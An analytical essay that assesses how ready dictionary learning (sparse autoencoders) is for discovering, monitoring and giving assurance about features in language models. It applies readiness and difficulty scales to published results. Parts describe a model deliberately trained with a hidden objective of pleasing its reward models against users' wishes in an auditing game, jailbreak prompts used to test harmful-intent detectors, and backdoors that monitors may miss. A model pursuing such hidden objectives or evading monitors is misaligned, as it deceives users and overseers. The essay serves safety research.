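Suppose two teams have each wired up twenty solar cells on a bench. One team's cells work well and now need a frame and time in a vacuum chamber. The other team's cells lose half their output within a week of sunlight, and nobody knows why. Both teams are at level 4, because a TRL records what people have demonstrated and doesn't measure how hard the next step will be. GAO likewise says that readiness assessments in general don't measure a project's risk or its ability to meet its cost and schedule goals.

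John Mankins proposed a companion scale to fill this gap, the research and development degree of difficulty, or R&D³. It has five levels, each with a rough probability that a normal research effort will succeed. The probability is 99% at level 1, 90% at level 2, 80% at level 3, 50% at level 4, and only 20% at level 5, because success there requires a fundamental breakthrough. Mankins also linked the levels to how a manager should spend money. One approach is enough for the easiest problems, harder problems call for several at once, and at level 5 basic research must come before choosing a design.

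James Bilbro, who also worked at NASA, developed a more detailed version called the advancement degree of difficulty, or AD². According to GAO, assessors answer questions about design and analysis, manufacturing, software, testing and operations. They use the answers to work out which activities would raise the technology to the next level, what those activities would cost, how long they would take and how likely they are to fail. The scale runs from 1, where the technology exists and needs little or no change, to 9, where nobody has an approach they could pursue with any confidence.

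These scales come closer than any TRL to separating engineering obstacles from fundamental ones. The lower levels describe increasingly large engineering obstacles, and the top level describes a missing idea. In 2003 the genome project's readiness for sequencing ordinary DNA was at its maximum, but its difficulty score for repetitive DNA would have been near the top. A single score for "genome sequencing" would have been wrong for either the ordinary DNA or the repetitive DNA.

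If a project needs three advances and each has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of getting all three is about 12%. Every remaining obstacle therefore needs its own rating, not just the next one.

An auditor can check a TRL against test reports, but a difficulty score is a forecast, and Mankins's percentages are rules of thumb. In 2009 the physicists at the National Ignition Facility would have rated ignition as fairly easy, based on simulations they hadn't tested. A score should therefore come with reasons, and at least one rating should come from someone other than the method's developers. A difficulty score also doesn't identify the kind of obstacle. People may give a 5 because an idea is missing or because they can't say what success would look like, and in the second case a breakthrough in method would not be enough.

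### When the parts don't work together

Parts that work separately can fail when connected. An integration readiness level, which runs from 0 to 9, scores the connection between two parts instead of the parts themselves. In the version GAO reprints, level 1 means somebody has a general plan for connecting them. At level 4 the connection works in a laboratory, at level 7 it works in a prototype under operational conditions, and at level 9 it has worked in actual use. Engineers can combine these scores with the TRLs of the parts to get a system readiness level. GAO notes that this method has been used much less than TRLs.

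A monitor built on dictionary learning would have at least four parts, which extract features, label them, decide when a combination of them is worrying, and act on the alarm. Each part could pass its own test and still not work properly with the others. For instance, the labels might accurately describe the texts that activate each feature but be poor guides to what the feature makes the model do, so the alarm would go off for the wrong reasons. TRLs for the separate parts would not reveal this, though a strict assessor would notice it at level 6, which requires a test of the whole system.

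Practitioners have reported similar problems. For *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, Alison Olechowski and colleagues (2015) interviewed staff at seven organizations and identified 15 difficulties with using the scale. They sorted these into three groups: system complexity, planning and review, and the validity of assessments. Integration belongs to the first group, and the tendency to score generously belongs to the last.

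Mihály Héder traced the scale's path from NASA to the European Union's research programmes. Wikipedia's *Technology readiness level* quotes his judgement that its "concreteness and sophistication" diminished as its use spread beyond space programmes. The definitions in GAO's guide support his judgement. At the Defense Department, level 7 means that a prototype has worked in an operational environment. The Department of Energy requires only a full-scale prototype in a "relevant" environment, and GAO says that organizations define "relevant" differently. A forecaster can therefore learn little from "TRL 7" without the definition behind it. For an AI model, "relevant environment" could mean anything from a public test set to a week of real users' conversations.

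### Readiness levels for machine learning

Alexander Lavin and colleagues (2022) adapted the scale in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*. Their ten levels run from first principles and early research at level 0 to deployment at level 9, with proof of concept at level 4 and the building of an application at level 6. After deployment, the team has to keep monitoring the system because the data it receives will change. Reviewers decide whether a project may move up, and a written card stays with the project to record what the team have tested, on what data, and what they still don't know.

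The most useful change Lavin and colleagues make to NASA's scale, which seems to run only upward, is to treat a return to an earlier level as a normal part of the process. They call this a switchback. Machine-learning teams often find at a late stage that their data were unsuitable or that their method fails on a new group of users. For a forecaster, this means that a project at a high level may still fall back to a lower one.

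Readiness levels work well when somebody knows the right answers. For a program that spots cracked parts in a factory, inspectors can label a few thousand photographs, and reviewers at each level can check the program against the inspectors' judgments, first on clean photographs and then on a working production line. Dictionary learning has no such labels for a model's true features, so reviewers could use the levels to assess how well it reconstructs activations, but not whether it finds those features.

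NASA's original scale has the same problem as early as level 3, which requires laboratory results that match a prediction. A meter can test the predicted efficiency of the solar cell, but it isn't obvious what measurement would test whether a feature labelled "deception" fits its label.

Researchers can get around this by testing the method on models with known workings or planted flaws. They then know the right answer, but not whether the test conditions are close enough to real use. GAO defines a relevant environment as one that simulates the most important and most stressing aspects of real use. By that definition, a planted flaw should be about as hard to find as one that arises by itself in training, but nobody knows how hard those are to find.

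The other way is to score the use instead of the features. This is enough for discovery, and mostly for monitoring, as long as testers can produce examples of the state in question. It fails for assurance, because no test covers mechanisms that nobody thought of. For assurance, the assessor should give no score, which GAO allows. Having no score is a worse sign than having a low one, because level 2 at least implies a level 3 that people could describe and try to reach.

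### A procedure for forecasters

The following steps take an afternoon for one method and one use. They borrow GAO's rules about evidence and Mankins's two scales.

1. Write down the use, the kind of model and the standard the method has to meet. "Dictionary learning" can't have a readiness level, but "dictionary learning for flagging harmful intent in a leading model" can.
2. List every part that the result depends on and that is new or has a new job, along with the connections between them. Include the people or models that read the output.
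3. Give each part the highest level for which there is a written test result, and note who ran the test, on which model, and how they knew the right answer. A promising demonstration with no report doesn't count. Where nobody could know the right answer, write "no score".
4. Take the lowest level as the score for the whole. If any essential part has no score, the whole has none.
5. For each part that falls short, describe what would raise it to the required level and name the known method that would do it. Then rate the difficulty from 1 to 5. If nobody can name a method, the rating is 5.
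6. Date the scores, and repeat the exercise when developers change the design of their models or after six months, whichever comes first.

Difficulty affects the probability that a method will ever meet the standard, while readiness affects how long it will take if it does. Forecasters can use the NASA figures to estimate how much time to add to the developers' own schedule, at least for methods at level 4 or above. They shouldn't average the two scores. A method at level 3 with a difficulty of 2 probably needs time and money, whereas one at level 6 with a difficulty of 5 may stay at level 6 no matter how long it is funded.

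## Whether dictionary learning is closing the gap

By October 2023, dictionary learning had worked on a one-layer model. Researchers have since run it on commercial models, compared it with methods that need less compute, and used it to look for hidden flaws. This work provides enough evidence to apply three of the five tests: demonstration, trend and diagnosis. On these tests, dictionary learning does best as a tool for discovery and worst as a means of assurance.

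### What scaling achieved

The main worry in 2023 was that dictionary learning would fail, or cost too much, on models large enough to matter. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* a test on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They wanted to know whether "pragmatic questions of engineering or more fundamental differences" in how large models work would stand in the way.

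They trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The loss fell roughly as a power law as computing power grew, and the team used this trend to plan the largest run. The main disappointment was that 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

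Many of these features were much more abstract than the Arabic-script feature of 2023. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another responds to bugs in code, such as a misspelled variable name in Python, C or Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers forced this feature to a high value on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. The researchers chose these examples, but 100 randomly sampled features also did better than 100 random neurons on an automated test of how well a written description predicts when they fire.

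A few weeks later, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) described an autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. They kept only the *k* strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero, instead of penalizing the sum of the strengths. They also changed how training starts and added a loss term that revives dead features. Only 7% of the features in their largest dictionary were dead, whereas up to 90% died in experiments without such measures. Dead features were fully an engineering obstacle, since researchers could count them, had some idea of the cause, and removed most of them with better training methods.

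The Claude and GPT-4 results settled the worry about scale in the form Anthropic had raised it, and showed that Anthropic's 2023 statement about the *next* obstacle was right. Getting from a one-layer model to readable features in a commercial one took eight months, with broadly the same method and a lot more computing power.

In August 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of hundreds of autoencoders covering every layer of two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Training it took more than a fifth of the computing power used for GPT-3. A second collection, for the Gemma 3 models, followed in December 2025. These models are too small to provide much evidence about scale, but the collections let outsiders test the method without paying for the training. Most of the critical results below come from the first collection.

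### From features to circuits

A list of features doesn't explain how a model reaches an answer. Templeton and colleagues began to address this by having Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The model has to work out the state before it can answer "Sacramento", and they found active features for some of the intermediate steps.

In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a more systematic method, circuit tracing, which relies on a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder uses features read from one layer to predict what the neurons in that layer and all later layers will add to the running total, whereas an autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one point in the model. Researchers can therefore replace the neurons with the transcoder. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of the active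 features, with arrows showing how strongly each one raises or lowers others. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

Circuit tracing addressed a separate doubt about whether features take part in the model's computation or merely accompany it. But the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When they replaced the neurons in an 18-layer research model with a transcoder, the resulting model picked the same next token as the original about half the time. To study a single prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back in so that the replacement matches the original exactly, but nobody can interpret the parts of the graph that represent those errors. Errors also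 tend to build up across layers. Bushnaq's metric measures the damage from inserting an autoencoder at one layer, and he notes that studying circuits of autoencoder features requires inserting autoencoders at several layers.

This passes the demonstration test for discovery on a commercial model, though only for some prompts. Assurance concerns the whole model, so a method that explains a quarter of the prompts does not partly achieve it.

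### Olah's five hurdles

In the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah listed five hurdles between dictionary learning and a mechanistic understanding of neural networks. Olah did not classify them, so the last column of the table applies the definitions of engineering and fundamental obstacles to each one.

| Hurdle | The problem | Kind of obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Dictionaries probably contain only a small share of a model's features | Engineering, unless the cost grows too fast |
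| Cross-layer superposition | Some features stretch over several layers, so a dictionary for one layer shows only part of them | Mostly engineering since 2025 |
| Attention superposition | Attention heads, which move information between tokens, may share jobs in the way that neurons share features | Conceptual in 2024, now mixed |
| Interference weights | Overlapping directions create connections between features that play no useful part in the computation | Conceptual |
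| Zooming out | Even a complete set of features and connections would be too large for anyone to grasp | Conceptual |

The cross-layer transcoder was designed for the second hurdle, and it works well enough that further progress looks like refinement. Attention is less settled, because circuit tracing originally took as given which earlier tokens the model attends to and did not explain why. Later in 2025, Anthropic published an extension that traces some of these attention patterns back to pairs of features, so researchers now have a method they can refine.

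In the three-colour example, the arrows for red and green are 120 degrees apart. If a later layer measures red by how far the activations point along red's arrow, green at full strength changes the reading by −1/2. A map of the connections will then show green suppressing red, although this suppression serves no purpose in the network. Such accidental connections are called interference weights, and with millions of features there could be an enormous number of them. More money would produce a larger map, but there is no accepted way to tell which of its connections are real. In a 2025 article in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers also suggested that global analysis of a model may be possible only if interference weights can safely be ignored, though they were not fully convinced of their own account.

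In 2023, Bricken and colleagues called zooming out a "fundamental barrier." Researchers have not agreed on what would count as solving it, so it falls under undefined targets as well as missing concepts.

Olah thought there were plausible ways to make progress soon on many of the five hurdles, and that researchers could work on them in parallel, whereas superposition had blocked nearly all the work that depended on it. Yet he also wrote that the final challenge, after these five, would be to "actually understand the neural network, now that you don't have fundamental barriers". This suggests he saw the five as fundamental barriers, though he may have used the word loosely. Nine months earlier he had called interpretability primarily an engineering problem, but he now expected these obstacles to be more than a matter of scale.

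The number of hurdles matters more to a forecaster than their order. If assurance needs progress on all five, and each independently has an 80% chance of success by some date, the chance of succeeding on all five is about 33%. Successes are probably correlated, which would raise that figure, but two or three of the hurdles deserve a starting estimate below 80%.

### Features too rare to find

The first hurdle, missing features, looks the most like an engineering problem, and it is the only one for which the sources support a rough estimate of the resources needed to overcome it.

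Olah starts from the dictionary that resolved about 13 million features, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and which streets cross. There must be at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks in each neighbourhood, so Olah infers that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, and probably more. He compares the missing features to dark matter because they affect the model's answers but remain unobserved.

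Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They then checked hundreds of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the text. Concepts tended to have features if their frequency was above a threshold slightly lower than one divided by the number of working features. A dictionary with 12 million working features therefore tends to include concepts that appear at least about once in 12 million tokens, while a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features.

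The cost grows faster than the dictionary, because a larger dictionary also needs more training text. If *N* is the number of features and *T* is the number of training tokens, then

$$\text{cost} \propto N \times T(N)$$

Templeton and colleagues reason that an autoencoder has to see each concept some fixed number of times, so the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the number of features, and compute must grow with the square of that number. A hundred times as many features would then take 10,000 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth on GPT-4, with training text rising as about the number of features to the power 0.65. At that rate, the same increase would take about 2,000 times as much compute. They point out that this pattern must break down eventually, because each feature would end up with almost no text to learn from.

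The weak point in Olah's inference is the assumption that everything a model knows about has its own feature. Templeton and colleagues give the counterexample of New York City, which a model could pick out by combining features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". If models represent coffee shops this way, the dictionary may be missing far fewer features than Olah's argument suggests. "At least a hundred times" is a reasonable guess about the number of things Claude knows but a much shakier one about the number of features, because nobody knows how often models combine features like this.

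How much the rare features matter depends on the use. Someone looking for leads can do without the coffee shop features. Someone monitoring for a named state can train the autoencoder on text in which that state is common. Neither approach works for assurance, because a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger, could be rarer than any coffee shop, and researchers who don't know the trigger can't collect text that contains it. Olah thought that features below some frequency might be effectively impossible to resolve without a significant breakthrough, and that it was very uncertain whether anyone could find a version of dictionary learning that is orders of magnitude more efficient. On Mankins's five-point scale of difficulty, that would put the missing features at 4 or 5 for assurance and perhaps at 2 for discovery.

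### An error that larger dictionaries leave behind

Suppose that somebody pays for the larger dictionaries anyway. The scaling curves from GPT-4 suggest that some of the error would remain. Gao and colleagues got a much better fit when they added a constant to their power law, an error that no number of features removes. Their formula depends on both the number of features *n* and the number *k* allowed to be active at once. With *k* set to 128, it becomes

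$$\text{error}(n) \approx 2.14\,n^{-0.22} + 0.18$$

where an error of 1 is what one would get by always guessing the average activations. For 16 million features the formula gives about 0.236. For 1.6 billion it gives about 0.200, and it never goes below 0.18. A hundredfold increase in the dictionary would therefore remove only about 15% of the error. Extrapolating a fitted curve that far is risky, and a better kind of autoencoder would have a different curve. But larger language models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and the leading models of December 2026 are several generations past GPT-4.

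Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find out what makes up the leftover error. They borrowed the phrase "dark matter" for everything the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which is broader than Olah's rare features. They used Gemma Scope, a similar collection for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activation vectors.

They subtracted the reconstruction from the activations to get an error vector for each token, then fit the best linear map from activations to errors. If the error comes only from features the dictionary lacks, a linear map should recover much of it, because each missing feature is a direction in the activations. The map predicted about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. They called the rest nonlinear error.

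In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the linear part of the error shrank as the dictionaries grew by more than an order of magnitude, but the nonlinear part stayed about the same, provided that the number of active features was held fixed. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part separately, the ones trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well and found less interpretable features. Leaving out the nonlinear error made the model's predictions worse in proportion to the error's size. Larger dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

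This is the closest thing dictionary learning has to LIGO's noise budget, because the parts add up to the whole and the researchers tested remedies for one of them, the nonlinear error. A slower, more careful way of choosing the active features reduced that error only slightly, which suggests that the encoder's single pass is not its main cause. Using the output of autoencoders from earlier layers helped more. But LIGO's engineers could trace each item in their budget to a physical cause, such as heat or shaking ground, whereas nonlinear error is defined mathematically and could have several causes. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain dense structure or noise that no sparse dictionary can describe. If they are right, capturing it will require a different kind of description rather than a bigger dictionary.

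The trend also depends on the measure used. The GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2% on the older measure, which compares the reconstruction with deleting the activations altogether, but only 10% on Bushnaq's stricter measure, the share of training compute preserved. Deleting the activations damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that an autoencoder can reconstruct artificial data well and still miss most of the data's true features.

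So dictionary learning passes the trend test for the number of readable features and fails it, on present evidence, for completeness.

### A contest with linear probes

Dictionary learning could be incomplete and still be the best tool available for monitoring. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in an experiment on detecting harmful intent, published in March 2025. Some of the prompts contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model to ignore its safety training.

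The detectors were trained on 4,046 prompts, including some jailbreaks, and tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks not seen in training. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those that quoted a dangerous request and asked only how many words it contained. A detector that had learned to react to alarming vocabulary would misclassify those prompts.

A linear probe detected harmful prompts better than detectors built on autoencoder features, even on unfamiliar prompts, where the researchers had expected the autoencoders to do well. A probe can use any direction in the activations, so it might rely on an accident of the training data, and a detector restricted to a few meaningful features should have less room to do that. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so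 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector built on a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training prompts. One built on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

In a further experiment, the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of on the original activations. On familiar test prompts, it scored only 0.002 lower than the original probe. On unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 lower, ranking about one pair in twenty wrongly where the original probe made almost no mistakes. The dictionary had dropped information that the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts.

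Smith and colleagues could not say why. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe was mixing many concepts, the autoencoder was working as intended, and the problem would be a limit of the approach. Or the concept may exist and the autoencoder failed to learn it, which better training might fix. They wrote that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues", which in effect means that dictionary learning does not yet pass the diagnosis test for this use. The experiment and similar results from other groups led the team to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

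One of those groups had tested the same idea much more widely. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 classification datasets, in conditions that they thought would favour autoencoders: few examples, imbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. On average, the autoencoder probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every condition. They did better on some individual datasets, but almost any method would do better on a few out of 113. A better test of their usefulness is to add autoencoders to the methods a researcher already has, and this gave no consistent improvement in the final result when researchers could already combine several other methods.

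The lead authors had hoped for a different answer. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising results misled them several times, only to disappear once they looked hard for a strong rival method. It also warns, as Anthropic had, that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

### AxBench

People want to use features both to detect concepts and to steer models, which means changing a model's behaviour by turning a feature up or down. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both tasks, using Gemma 2 2B and 9B and 500 concepts. The concepts came from published labels of Gemma Scope features, which should have helped the autoencoders. The other methods got 144 synthetic examples per concept. For steering, a language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading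 fluently. The benchmark combined the grades so that one low grade sharply reduced the overall score.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting in plain words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, a cheap method | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
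| Autoencoder, feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, a very simple method, beat the autoencoders on both tasks. It takes the difference between the average activations on texts with the concept and the average on texts without it. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model's internals, scored 0.914 on detection.

The two autoencoder rows suggest that bad labels are one reason for the poor results. Using the examples to choose the feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so a useful feature was often in the dictionary under a different label. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels, which a language model wrote, were partly to blame. Bad labels can be fixed, but choosing the feature this way did not improve steering.

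Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further with the labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts, and looked for features that fired often on posts with a given tag and rarely on others. Steering Gemma 2 9B with features labeled this way came close to the LoRA results in *AxBench* but remained below prompting. The comparison favors autoencoders more than it appears to, because the procedure keeps only the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag and uses a different set of concepts. It shows that the best features are good, but not how good the typical one is. Even so, it is a success on the diagnosis test, because critics reported a failure, somebody proposed a cause, and removing that cause recovered much of the lost performance.

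Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model. They see its value in research, where it can confirm that a label is right, and don't recommend it for products.

### What autoencoders are for

In an exchange with the DeepMind team, Sam Marks argued that the probing experiments tested the wrong thing. In his view, they tested whether sparse probes, which depend on a few sensible concepts, generalize better than ordinary ones, and the answer might be no even with a perfect dictionary, where every feature is readable and none is missing. A fairer test would have a person read the features that a classifier uses and remove the ones it shouldn't. Neel Nanda replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that a narrow loss would have worried him less than such a wide gap. He had also changed his mind because of the results as a whole, including missing features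 and the scarcity of convincing successes.

The case for dictionaries over probes is stronger for discovery than for monitoring. Someone who already has labelled examples of harmful prompts has little need for a dictionary, but Marks wants interpretability for cases where nobody can collect such examples. He and his colleagues tested this on a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies. Profession and gender were correlated in the training data, so the classifier had learned to rely on gender. The researchers found the gender features and switched them off, without using any examples that broke the correlation. Somebody later showed that deleting gendered words from the text also works well. Marks granted that this task was easier than he had thought, but he did not concede that every such task would be easy.

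Marks made a larger concession too. He agreed that the many people who had valued autoencoders as a step towards listing everything in a model that might be dangerous "probably do have a big update to make", though he had never counted on that plan himself. So one of the method's best-known defenders roughly agrees with its critics about its use for assurance.

The remaining successes are mostly in discovery. While preparing their experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best autoencoder features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data, which also helped the rival probes, so the final comparison understates the autoencoder's contribution. They thought they could have found the problem in other ways with more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues did find such flaws with simpler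 tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists other promising cases, including one in which autoencoders identified misaligned features in a model trained to predict human preferences, but notes that each studied a single example and that the rival methods varied in quality.

The most realistic trial was the auditing game that Anthropic published in March 2025. Its researchers trained a model with the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed the scoring models used in training would reward, even where users would not want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this objective. Three teams found it using autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it.

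That demonstrates discovery under fairly realistic conditions, with a known right answer. It is much weaker evidence that the autoencoders were necessary. The three successful teams could see both the inside of the model and its training data, while the fourth could see neither, and Marks accepts that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using autoencoders. A contest like the one in the discovery question, in which both sides have the training data, would separate the effect of the autoencoders from the effect of access to the data.

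## Whether there is a well-defined target to find

Dictionary learning assumes that a model has a definite set of features and that researchers could recognise them. Nobody has a list of these features for any language model, and one may not exist, so it is unclear what number could satisfy the measure test. The test for a known bar is whether any theorem shows that the list cannot be found.

Artificial data are a good place to start, because whoever makes the data knows the answer.

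### An experiment with known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026) used 3,200 invented features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. It created artificial activations by adding together about 20 features at a time, at varying strengths, and trained four sparse autoencoder designs on these activations. It gave every autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct number active at once, two numbers that nobody knows for a real model.

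In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on every input, recovered 43%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance in the activations.

The feature frequencies help explain this. The researchers spread them evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. The autoencoders found mostly common features. A dictionary can therefore lack more than half the features and still cover nearly all the activity, so explained variance hardly changes when rare features are missing.

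Rarity is only part of the explanation. When the researchers made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs found almost none (one closely matched only 3 of the 3,200) and still explained about 67% of the variance. With so many directions packed into 100 dimensions, quite different dictionaries can rebuild the same data moderately well. The researchers think TopK's strict limit allows fewer of these alternatives.

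In that case the target existed and one design could find it, so the problem was with the other designs. But the artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones. On a second artificial data set with correlated features, the researchers measured the average cosine similarity between each true feature and the nearest learned one. A similarity of 1 means the two have the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. With 20 features active at once, TopK scored 0.64 and the others scored between 0.31 and 0.44.

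### Scores that partly random dictionaries can match

Nobody can count the recovered features in a real model, so researchers rely on indirect scores. *Sanity Checks* tested those scores by training deliberately handicapped autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. The "frozen decoder" version kept the feature directions at random values, and the "frozen encoder" version did the same with the weights that determine what activates each feature. The "soft-frozen" version let each direction move, but required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

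The usual test of readability checks how well a written description predicts when a feature is active. Trained autoencoders scored 0.90 on this test, and partly random ones scored 0.87. The table gives three other scores for one design. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as a language or a profession. Editing measures whether changing some features can switch the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan without also changing its answer for which language is spoken in Paris.

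| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A high score on these tests is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features. Among more than 70,000 features, some will match almost any concept by luck. The 2023 experiment compared features with neurons, which are a weaker baseline than a partly random dictionary.

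However, the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any other direction, because nearly all directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are close to right angles with the start. It could therefore learn much about a real feature. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.3 with most other directions, editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64. Most of the score remained, which supports the researchers' conclusion. The tests still have some use, since with three training runs of each version, the trained autoencoders did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

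None of this shows that the trained dictionaries are wrong, since a dictionary of the model's real features might get the same 0.90. The researchers describe their result as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Whether the benchmarks are reliable

An imperfect score can still help in choosing the better of two autoencoders. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection, can do even that. He scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds, tracked other autoencoders' scores during training, and compared the scores with the right answer on artificial data.

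Two of the tests failed badly. Both switch off the features most associated with a concept and check whether this affects the intended classifier. At some settings, their scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. One test's scores varied by 23% between repeated runs on the same autoencoder.

Chanin then trained four similar autoencoders, three times each, and found that only 7 of 34 measures could reliably separate them. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, which had already proved a poor guide to finding features in the artificial data. The measures' rankings of very different autoencoders were moderately correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the correlation fell to 0.08 for similar ones. A team that runs the tests once to choose between two versions of its method may therefore mistake noise for a real difference.

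The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 data sets instead of 5. This suggests that ordinary engineering can remove much of the noise, but even a precise score is useful only to the extent that it tracks the goal.

### Different dictionaries from different runs

If a model has one true list of features, two good attempts to find it should agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random starting weights. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across different starting weights. They recommend treating the features an autoencoder learns as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a universal list of what the model uses.

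Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, to see which features change from run to run. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10% in almost none.

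The unstable features were active less often, and descriptions of them more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Switching off many unstable features made the model's predictions only slightly worse, while switching off a quarter as many stable ones worsened them much more. This is reassuring if the aim is to discover how a model works, but less so if the aim is to show that it is safe, because we would expect a backdoor feature to be rarely active and have little effect on ordinary text.

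Unstable features changed individually between runs, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space. This can happen because different sets of axes can describe the same space. On a flat map, for example, one person might describe every point by its distance north and east, and another by its distance north-east and south-east. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data, in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the autoencoders partly recovered the plane. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it explains all of them in GPT-2.

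Extra training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. An older design that penalizes total strength had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less well. Pooling features from many runs and keeping those that reappeared most often produced a more stable dictionary that reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one.

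Checking stability can also reveal failures that the readability test would miss. Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, still produced features with convincing descriptions, but few of those features reappeared in other runs.

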